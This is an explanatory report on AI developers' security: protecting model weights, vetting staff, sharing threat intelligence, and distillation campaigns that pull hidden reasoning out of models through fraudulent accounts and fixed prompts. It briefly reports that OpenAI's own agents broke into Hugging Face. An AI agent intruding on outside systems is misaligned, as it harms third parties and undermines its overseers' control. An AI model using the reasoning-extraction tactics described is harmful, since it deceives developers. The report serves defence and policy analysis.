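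Security experts consider this hardware important. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work on AI security. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing and using weights came eighth. Neither was among the top six for cost-effectiveness, which were mostly frameworks, guidance and testing. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, but the conflicts they disclose concern testing, auditing and standards more than chips.

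Attestation covers the chip and its software, but a developer may also want to know that nobody has swapped or altered the model itself. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reports building a prototype that runs on the systems that serve customers and checks whether answers come from a specific set of weights. As part of this work, Anthropic began signing all the text that passes between its internal systems, which has so far exposed one rare and harmless error.

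### The operator's staff and other customers

When a developer rents servers from a data-centre operator, the operator's administrators may be able to remotely restart them, update their firmware and manage the software that divides each machine between customers. On a server without confidential computing, this access may be enough to read the weights from memory. Two-person authorisation at the developer wouldn't stop these administrators, because they don't need the developer's permission to get access.

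Developers currently rely partly on contracts to control access at data centres run by others. Anthropic requires outside companies that host its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including code review by more than one person, audit logs, protection against insiders and approval of access to deployed models. OpenAI promises that nobody will get access at data centres in partner countries without its direct approval, and that it will monitor and audit that access. Such rules deter an operator's employees who fear being caught, but they are weaker against an operator, or a government with power over one, that decides to break them.

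Anthropic's definitions also leave unclear whether its security standard covers theft by a cloud provider's technicians. A technician who can reach a server that processes weights resembles a sophisticated insider, a threat the standard excludes. But if the technician's employer ordered the theft, it would look like corporate espionage, which the standard covers. This matters because Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon and Google, which develop their own AI models.

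A developer can rely less on the operator's software by renting "bare-metal" machines, which come without the operator's usual management software, but it then has to secure more of the machine itself. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres to its roadmap, because it was building more of its own data centres and using more bare-metal machines.

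Other customers of the same data centre might attack a developer's machines over a shared network, or alter the firmware of a rented machine before the developer takes it over. Isolating tenants from each other addresses the network attack, and OpenAI has proposed doing so, along with trusted computing for AI chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. On chips built to the SL5 Standard, signed firmware and attestation would address firmware tampering by letting the next tenant check what is installed.

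People who only use a developer's chatbot or programming interface have much less access. They send and receive text, but never control the machine that holds the weights.

### What the controls cost researchers

Researchers often work by changing a few lines of code, running them and looking at the result. In a weight enclave, they would have to test and sign each program first, so an experiment that now takes minutes could take hours or days. Developers could move some experiments outside the enclave, but not those that need to read the weights.

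In February 2026, Anthropic proposed a small-scale imitation of a highly secure research environment to try to measure this burden. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes plans for isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. The company postponed the deadline for the initial phase from mid-May to the end of September to concentrate on more ordinary security improvements. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

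By October Anthropic was somewhat more positive. It had run work in prototype environments to test the loss of productivity, though the roadmap gives no figure for that loss. It planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. Running a finished model in isolation is probably easier than doing research there, since the model's software changes less often than research code. The prototypes left out most of the physical security, so they tested only part of what SL5 would require.

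After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened the security of the environments in which it trains and tests models. It writes that this brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". SecurityWeek reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks, held back its largest planned run and moved untrusted code into stronger isolation. OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its own models, so these delays don't show how much protecting weights alone would slow research.

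Training one model across several sites would be disrupted most. The sites normally have to exchange updates to the model's parameters throughout the run, often every few seconds. If an update is as large as the one-terabyte model, a single exchange over a one-megabit connection would take 93 days. Couriers could carry far more data on disks, but each trip would take hours, so the sites would have to work separately for long periods between exchanges.

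Thiergart and colleagues suggest that couriers might be able to carry updates between sites during reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Each site could work on its own for a day before the updates are exchanged. They call the idea speculative, and they don't know whether any long-distance connection can be secure enough against the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in series. If none can, they expect the rule on physical media to severely restrict training across sites or make it impossible. A developer would then have to fit its largest training runs into a single facility, which would be especially hard for companies that rent chips from several operators.

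## How are employees and contractors vetted?

Technical controls reduce the number of people a developer has to trust, but someone still has to hold the encryption keys, repair the machines and write the code that handles the weights. Developers need to decide whom to trust with each kind of access, and to notice when someone is no longer trustworthy.

Even ordinary employees have opportunities to spy. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, for allegedly planting an audio recorder, concealed in toilet paper, in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, which carries Reuters' reporting, describes a court filing alleging that Alfozan had also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The filing also alleges that he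 was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. His lawyer, in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that prosecutors had charged Alfozan only under a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

### Five tiers of trust

The SL5 Standard assigns every position in a company to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the position's access to the most sensitive models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the model weights. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact boundaries of the middle levels to a separate document.

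| Tier | Checks before access | Later checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Background disclosure form | Rescreening every 18 months, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Non-disclosure agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Same | Periodic criminal checks, account audits | Same |
| SenL-3 | Same | Stricter than SenL-2 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
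| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the candidate and references | Stricter than SenL-3 | Also give notice of travel and acknowledge two-person authorisation |
| SenL-5 | Same as SenL-4 | Rescreening every 13 months, intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Also follow custodian rules and accept restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. The company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. It screens people again if they move to a higher tier or if monitoring raises a concern. Anyone who starts work before the checks are finished needs extra safeguards in the meantime.

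Because physical access can get around network controls, only SenL-5 staff may enter a site's protected red zone without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and repair technicians, needs one. Even SenL-5 staff may not be there alone, because the interviews and form might miss a disloyal custodian.

Keeping two highly vetted people in one red zone around the clock requires 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees, before counting holidays or escorts for technicians.

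Tiered vetting also works only if the company restricts access to information by the same tiers. According to The Indian Express, most of OpenAI's code was in one repository, so anyone with access to it could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories and that the shared one contains no model weights. If junior engineers can read most of a company's methods, the company has to either vet nearly all of them as if they held sensitive posts or restrict what they can read. Researchers cited in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) favour tighter restrictions.

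### Watching for trouble after hiring

Someone who was honest when hired may later run into debt, fall out with a manager or come under pressure from a foreign government. An insider-threat programme looks for such changes. Under the SL5 Standard, the programme includes staff from information security, personnel security, human resources, legal and physical security, and warning signs can lead to suspended access.

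The *Insider Risk Policy* (2026) of Trellix, a cybersecurity company, lists indicators of insider risk that cover job performance, breaches of security rules, technical activity, finances, alcohol and drug misuse, personal conduct and crime. Many of these indicators are common among people who will never steal anything, so an indicator is at most a reason to look more closely at someone.

Developers are recruiting specialists in insider threats. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) cites figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks job advertisements, showing that Anthropic had 33 postings related to insider threats in 2026, up from 14 the year before, while OpenAI had 22, up from 9. OpenAI's advertisement for a senior investigator asks for at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance. In early 2024 it asked for only three years' experience for an internal-risk investigator. The advertisements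 show that the companies want these staff, but not that they have working programmes, and a former Secret Service agent quoted by Huxiu says both are struggling to fill the posts. Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA.

OpenAI also trains its staff to recognise approaches from spies. In one scenario described by Mint, a spy with a child keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground and asks an OpenAI employee about work. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings.

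Executives are harder to supervise because the security team works for them. Huxiu reports that security teams lack veto power and gives an estimate that about 90 percent of companies ignore the risk of a compromised executive. The basis for that figure is unclear, but the problem is plausible because executives often have wide access and can grant themselves exceptions.

### What a government clearance adds

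A government investigator and an employer may ask many of the same questions, for instance about foreign relatives, debts and past jobs. But the government can check the answers against law-enforcement and intelligence files that are closed to companies. Lying on the government's form is also a federal crime, whereas an applicant who lies to an employer mainly risks losing the job.

The government can also use polygraph (lie detector) tests, which ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Frequently Asked Questions* lists among the requirements for some access to the most sensitive intelligence. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act prohibits most private employers from using them on job applicants. Polygraphs are unreliable, so the ban may not weaken these employers' vetting much.

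Government vetting continues after a clearance is granted. DCSA (2026), the US defence agency that vets contractors, now vets their cleared staff continuously instead of reinvestigating them periodically, and requires them to submit an updated questionnaire every five years. Screening under the SL5 Standard's private tiers is repeated more often, but with access to fewer records.

A developer can't get security clearances for its researchers just by asking, because clearances are for access to classified information and a company's model weights are normally private property. Employees who also work on a classified contract can qualify, which is why Thiergart and colleagues mention such contracts as a possible route. Citizenship is still an obstacle, since a Department of Defense directive on contractors refers to security clearances for US citizens and only "limited access authorization"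 for immigrants.

### Legal limits on employers

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers criminal and employment checks as well as credit reports. An employer that buys a report from a background-check company needs the applicant's written permission and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Federal agencies can withhold that copy in some national security investigations, but private companies have no such exemption.

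In California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, state law requires an employer using an outside investigator to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain written authorisation and let the applicant request a copy of the report, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves. Disclosure would show a spy what the company suspected, but an innocent applicant whom the investigator had confused with somebody else would have no other way to discover the mistake.

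Employers also can't exclude whole nationalities on their own initiative. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally prohibits employers from rejecting permanent residents or refugees for not being citizens. Both laws have exceptions for certain security requirements that the government imposes, but a company's general fear of espionage doesn't qualify. Alfozan was a permanent resident, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*, so OpenAI generally could not have turned him down merely for being Saudi.

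US export law can require companies to restrict access by nationality, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

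Just Security recommends that developers adapt technology control plans, which defence contractors and chip makers have used for decades to manage access by foreign staff. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or run tests involving weapons or hacking would face questions about travel, business ties and contacts in certain countries. The few who could move raw weights would face the closest scrutiny. Developers would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can generate controlled information that is not in any stored file.

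No general exception lets Chinese nationals see controlled technology without a licence, and US policy is to refuse them licences for military technical data. Just Security suggests excluding them from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, but not from models in general.

### Why nationality matters so much

Just Security cites a CSET estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. This figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so a citizens-only rule would exclude a smaller share. The share at each developer is not public.

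Some politicians consider vetting inadequate for Chinese citizens. In January 2026, eleven US senators asked the energy secretary to bar them from the national laboratories. About 3,200 had received permission to work there in the 2024 fiscal year. The senators argue that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services and that Beijing intimidates people overseas, according to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*, which relays reporting from The Epoch Times. This is a serious objection to background checks, because a loyal researcher with a clean record could still give in to threats against relatives.

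However, a ban would be crude, because it would exclude many people who would never spy and do nothing about recruits from other countries. Just Security favours judging people by their contacts and conduct, and warns that China is the main alternative destination for researchers whom US companies turn away. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that denying scientists research grants over their affiliations can push them towards foreign backers.

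China tries to keep its AI researchers in the country. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported in May 2026 that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad. In September, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the rule now covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. Both articles come from Bloomberg and rely on unnamed sources, and the number of people affected is unclear.

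China has also published rules on exit bans, in force since 15 September. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the rules are not specific to AI but cover people deemed to endanger "industrial or technological security". Travel curbs can make it harder for a rival to recruit or question an engineer, but they may also lead ambitious engineers to emigrate before they are important enough to need permission.

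### Should the government vet key staff?

Thiergart and colleagues call their tiers the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearances, but doubt that they are sufficient against the strongest states. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes personnel security in a proposed national programme to protect AI systems. The best argument for government involvement is that an agency may already know things an employer would have little chance of discovering, such as that an applicant's business partner works for a foreign intelligence service.

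In a June 2026 presidential memorandum, the government offered to help with vetting. Just Security suggests that agencies keep the sensitive information and give developers only a recommendation on access. This would protect intelligence sources, but an employee could lose a career over evidence that neither they nor the employer had seen. An independent appeal would reduce that danger, though the people hearing it would need to see the secret evidence.

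The Pentagon plans to use software to screen researchers it funds for ties to China. It announced the plan after a watchdog found two officials overseeing more than 27,000 research awards. Some academics fear a repeat of mistakes made under the China Initiative, a programme of the first Trump administration. Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists under the initiative and later dropped nearly all the charges. David Cattler, who led the government's main vetting agency until September 2025, considers automated tools useful for finding patterns but wants human analysts to judge context and intent.

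Even a good check produces mostly false alarms when spies are rare. If a company has 5,000 employees, five of them spies, a check that flags 80 percent of spies and 2 percent of everyone else would flag four spies and about 100 innocent people. Limiting intensive checks to a few sensitive posts reduces false accusations, and is a better answer to critics than promising more accurate software.

Government clearances would not settle the matter either. Edward Snowden and the CIA officer Aldrich Ames both had them.

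### Employees who raise the alarm

Closer monitoring could also deter staff from reporting dangers. According to NIST's catalogue, which Thiergart and colleagues reprint, "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with coworkers often precede some insider crimes. An engineer who keeps complaining that the company ignores safety could fit that description.

Employees who raise security concerns do part of the security team's job, and a company can lose that help by discouraging complaints. For example, five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board, beginning before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

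Companies can reply that they must be able to investigate leaks. Huxiu reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after one such investigation. NIST advises involving lawyers in monitoring to ensure that it complies with the law. Cases are harder when an employee takes confidential documents to prove wrongdoing, because the copying looks the same in a log whether the documents are for a regulator or a competitor.

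The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. California's general whistleblower law prohibits employers from retaliating against employees who report suspected violations to the authorities or to someone in the company with the power to investigate.

California's SB 53 adds whistleblower protection for staff at frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, which would include a company's failure to follow its published plan for securing weights. A researcher outside those roles would have to rely on the general law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not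 necessarily warnings about a danger that breaks no law.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Anonymity is hard to guarantee on a company laptop that records every login and file transfer. A developer could let staff use the channel from personal devices and keep the channel's records from the insider-threat team, but employees would still have to trust the developer not to check who had used it.

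## What threat intelligence do AI companies share with one another?

A spy or fraudster who fails at one developer can try the next, so what the first company learned may help the second. The most concrete threat intelligence is technical traces, such as the internet addresses attackers use and the accounts they open. These go out of date quickly, because an attacker can rent new addresses within minutes. Knowledge of methods lasts longer, so a description of how fraudsters spread their requests over hundreds of accounts is still useful after they have replaced every account. Developers can also warn each other about weaknesses in models, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) that works on several companies' models. They can share warnings about people who pose as recruiters or IT staff to trick employees, too.

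### An invented alert

Suppose developer A notices a suspicious group of accounts and sends developer B this alert:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Marking | TLP:AMBER+STRICT |
| First seen | 3 March, 09:40 UTC |
| Activity | About 400 new accounts asking for step-by-step reasoning on maths problems |
| Traces | Addresses in the range 203.0.113.0/24; the same opening sentence in every prompt; each account reaches its daily limit within an hour |
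| Confidence | High that one group runs the accounts, low on who it is |
| Request | Check for the same pattern and reply |
| Contact | A named analyst at developer A |

Several of these fields match what the FBI asks for when organisations report suspicious activity. AHA's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists the details the FBI requests, including the time and type of activity, the number of people affected and a point of contact.

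B's analysts search their logs for the address range and the opening sentence. The addresses alone would be poor grounds for blocking anyone, since unrelated customers may use the same cloud provider. If 900 accounts use those addresses but only 60 also send the sentence, B might limit those 60, ask their holders to verify their identity, and keep the logs. B then tells A what it found, including any new addresses.

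The marking comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams widely use. Under AMBER+STRICT, B may show the alert only to its own staff who need it, so B must ask A before forwarding the address range to the cloud company that hosts its models. Under plain AMBER, B could also inform clients who need to protect themselves. RED restricts a message to the individuals who received it, GREEN allows it to circulate among other security teams, and CLEAR sets no limit.

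No technical control prevents B from ignoring the marking, though A could then stop sending alerts. The marking also doesn't control how B uses the information internally, which matters when the two companies compete.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has tried to solve that problem with a voluntary agreement, which all six members signed in March 2025, according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

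Members can share vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways of poisoning training data. They can also share threats, which are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, along with details of likely attackers and the technical traces they leave. The agreement also covers "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. These go beyond ordinary threat intelligence because they concern what a member's own model can do.

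Recipients may use the information only for nine safety and security purposes, including detecting threats, testing models and fixing their own systems. For example, one company could use a jailbreak shared by another to make its own model more resistant, but not to make its product more attractive. This limit would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who has learned something about a rival's model can't forget it when working on something else.

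According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, only members can receive information shared under the agreement. The Forum had previously tried out briefings based on members' publications, including jailbreaks found by Anthropic and threat reports from OpenAI.

The Forum has published little about results. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. They also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May the Forum wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no example of an attack that an alert had stopped. It also didn't say how many alerts had been shared,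 so outsiders can't tell whether members use the channel daily or a few times a year. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public, which leaves its enforcement unclear.

### What the companies publish

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also publish public threat reports. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), congressional testimony by the Forum's director, draws on Google's and Anthropic's reports. Those reports describe hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea using AI in their operations, malware that uses an AI model to write harmful functions while it runs, and relatively unskilled criminals selling ransomware made with AI.

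These reports mostly cover outsiders' misuse of the companies' models, so they are a poor source on break-ins at the companies themselves. OpenAI's 2023 breach, for example, became public through a newspaper. The companies can only count the abuse they detect, and readers can't check who was behind it because the account records are private. As with published security plans, some omissions are sensible because the details would help attackers.

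### Distillation

Distillation campaigns are the clearest case for sharing, because the people running them can spread their requests across several developers. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is an ordinary technique that companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses "adversarial" for covert copying from another company's model, which often violates that company's terms of use. The copier still needs chips and engineers to train its own model.

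The most useful material for copying a model is the reasoning it writes before its final answer, because a new model trained on that text can learn how to solve a problem as well as the answer. Developers usually hide most of this reasoning. Copiers try to extract it by asking for step-by-step explanations, by having the model criticise somebody else's reasoning, or by asking how it would grade an answer. Honest users make all these requests too, so a single request is very weak evidence of copying, though a pattern across thousands of accounts can be stronger evidence.

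According to congressional testimony by Mahmood, OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that about 20,000 of those accounts were linked to a single proxy network, a commercial service that resells access.

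OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then reportedly began exchanging detection methods and information about violations through the Forum. The evidence is fairly thin. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, an online article for businesses, relays an April Bloomberg report. IAPS also describes developers sharing technical indicators of distillation, but "on an ad hoc basis". Some sharing has probably taken place, though its extent is unclear.

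Anthropic published much larger numbers in its September threat report, which accused seven Chinese companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives totals for four of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Method described by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | A fixed instruction in each request made Claude reveal its reasoning; more than 3,500 accounts |
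| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | Forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Diverted requests from people using its models through outside tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | June to July | Rotated accounts to extract reasoning, then cleaned it up for training |

The totals cover different periods, which makes DeepSeek's campaign look smaller than it was. It averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's 1.6 million. The four totals add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure, but part of that increase may come from better detection.

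According to Anthropic, Claude was answering Moonshot customers who thought they were talking to Moonshot's own Kimi model. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that one forwarded question, linked to China's People's Liberation Army, was a request to analyse surveillance footage. Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's more advanced Fable model, but found it too well defended and moved to Opus 4.6. A company in that position could just as easily move to another developer's model, and that developer would then benefit from a warning.

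### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory accusing six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of "industrial-scale" distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from late 2024 onwards. Anthropic's list of seven leaves out StepFun but includes Xiaomi and SenseTime.

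The agencies described a grey market of "transfer stations", proxies that resell access cheaply and conceal where requests come from. Some requests went through cloud companies and aggregators (services that offer many developers' models through one interface), which removed identifying data. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that if a developer blocked one route, the system automatically switched to another. StepFun allegedly pooled its employees' accounts and spread the work across them.

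The advisory is only partly independent confirmation of the developers' accusations. The agencies reported that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which Anthropic had already reported in February. They also cited industry disclosures about proxy networks. They may have had their own intelligence, but an outside reader can't separate it from what the companies told them.

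The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million for its V3 model is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. But most of the American models they listed as DeepSeek's targets, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek published that figure in December 2024, so they could have helped only with later versions of V3, not the original.

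The agencies were cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. In November, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. This shows that Beijing supports the technique, but not that it ordered companies to open fraudulent accounts.

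The agencies advised developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and for groups of accounts that behave alike. They also suggested giving suspected copiers worse answers without telling them, because a copier who knew could find a way around it. This could spoil a copier's training data, but a customer suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and wouldn't know to complain.

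They called for model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to share information with one another. SecureWorld points out that they did not specify who should organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would have.

Anthropic has since estimated that its own new methods cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99 percent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). It restricted how reasoning data moves between accounts, used a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic also says it turned away significant revenue.

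The estimate is early and comes from Anthropic, which can only measure the copying it recognises. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* (The Straits Times) reports that Anthropic claims a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. If that refers to individual requests, a service with ten million legitimate requests a day could wrongly block up to 10,000 of them. Copiers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. According to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, this is much harder to stop than direct attacks.

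### The replies, and whether this is theft

None of the six companies responded when The Next Web asked for comment on the advisory. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In talks with US officials in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against cases that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

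The accused companies have a reasonable legal argument, even if they haven't made it publicly. Distillation itself is not illegal, and nobody has alleged that these companies broke into Anthropic's servers or copied its weights. In February, Anthropic accused them of violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. IAPS wants the US government to consider sanctions, but acknowledges that treating a model's capabilities as a trade secret would be a new interpretation of the law.

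American developers could also be accused of hypocrisy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points to lawsuits in which authors, artists and media organisations allege that AI companies trained on their work illegally. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that US developers build on Chinese models as well. These are open models, however, released for others to use.

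"Breach of terms" understates the alleged conduct. Opening thousands of accounts under false identities and tricking a model into revealing hidden text is deception, even if no law on hacking or trade secrets covers it. It is unclear how much the copiers gain. IAPS notes that a stronger model's answers do not always improve the model trained on them, and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning.

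### Why rivals hold back

Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing on prices or jointly refusing to serve a customer. If several developers ban the same accounts after an alert, the bans could look like a boycott. The invented alert reduces this risk by leaving B to check its own records and decide what to do. For similar reasons, the Forum had its members' lawyers help define the agreement's narrow scope.

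Distillation is a harder case because the suspects are also competitors. When American developers cooperate to shut out Moonshot, they protect both their security and their market. In June, Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law, and wrote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Federal protections for sharing cyber-threat data were written with hacking in mind, so they may not cover sharing data about a paying customer who breaks the terms of service.

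In its updates, the Forum describes safeguards for intellectual property and competition law, but none specifically for customers' privacy. Addresses, payment details and prompts can identify innocent people, and a company that shares them too freely may break its promises to its users. Developers can reduce this risk by sharing patterns, such as the opening sentence in the invented alert, and leaving out names and full conversations.

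A company may also fear that admitting a weakness will embarrass it or attract a regulator's attention. The Forum therefore keeps exchanges confidential and recommends that governments design sharing arrangements so that taking part does not trigger a duty to report. This should make companies more candid with one another, but a regulator could also miss an incident that several competitors know about.

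The worry about helping a competitor is probably the hardest to remove. A developer that shares its detection method gives away something it paid to develop, and may lose an advantage if copiers move on to a rival's model. The limits on use protect the sender to some extent, but they don't reward it for sharing. Reciprocity might provide that reward, since others may stop sending useful information to a company that never contributes.

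### Who is left out

xAI is not a member of the Forum, although the agencies listed Grok among the models that Chinese companies had copied from. Smaller developers and the aggregators through which some of the requests passed are also outside. IAPS reports that smaller model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators currently lack the expertise to defend themselves well, and suggests that NIST develop minimum standards for them. The proxy services have no interest in joining, because they make money from the traffic that developers want to stop.

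Hugging Face isn't a member either. After Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. An established channel between the two companies might have shortened that delay.

The Forum announced in February 2026 that it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May. The US government has separately proposed an AI-ISAC, an information-sharing body for the sector, which could include companies outside the Forum.

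## How does threat intelligence pass between companies and governments?

A developer sees only what happens on its own systems, whereas an intelligence agency may learn of an attack while the attackers are still planning it, for instance by reading their messages. Developers also have information that agencies want, such as which foreign groups use their models and what an unreleased model can do to widely used software.

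In the United States, companies and agencies exchange most of this information voluntarily, through channels that the government created for different purposes.

| Channel | Purpose | Basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC playbook | Reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities to CISA | Guidance without legal force | Published in 2025 |
| AI-ISAC | Exchange of AI threat intelligence between companies and with government | White House AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Apparently not launched |
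| ANCHOR-CI | Advice and discussion between infrastructure owners and government | Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act | Set up in mid-2026, initially for two years |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Legal protection for companies that share threat data | Federal law of 2015 | Due to expire on 11 December |
| Gold Eagle | Finding and repairing flaws in software | Executive Order 14409 | Launched in summer 2026 |
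| Early access to models | Government tests of models' hacking abilities | Executive Order 14409 | Discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic, details unpublished |
| Partnerships through the NSA | Threat intelligence, vetting and data-centre security for developers | Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | Due by 3 October, results unclear |

### CISA and the missing AI-ISAC

CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, works with companies and foreign agencies through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC). In 2025 it published a playbook on how members can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems. The playbook also describes how shared information is protected and what CISA does after receiving a report. But it is only guidance, so it doesn't guarantee that CISA will send anything useful back.

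CISA may also lack the staff to do so. It lost roughly a third of its workforce after the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know who should receive their threat intelligence. CISA did not initially have access to Anthropic's Mythos model, although other agencies did, and it hadn't replaced its chief AI officer. It has since announced plans to hire more than 300 people, but rebuilding trust between analysts and their contacts at companies takes time.

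An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a body through which the companies in a sector exchange threat intelligence. The White House called for an AI ISAC in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. It would probably let AI companies compare threats and brief the government, which could then warn others.

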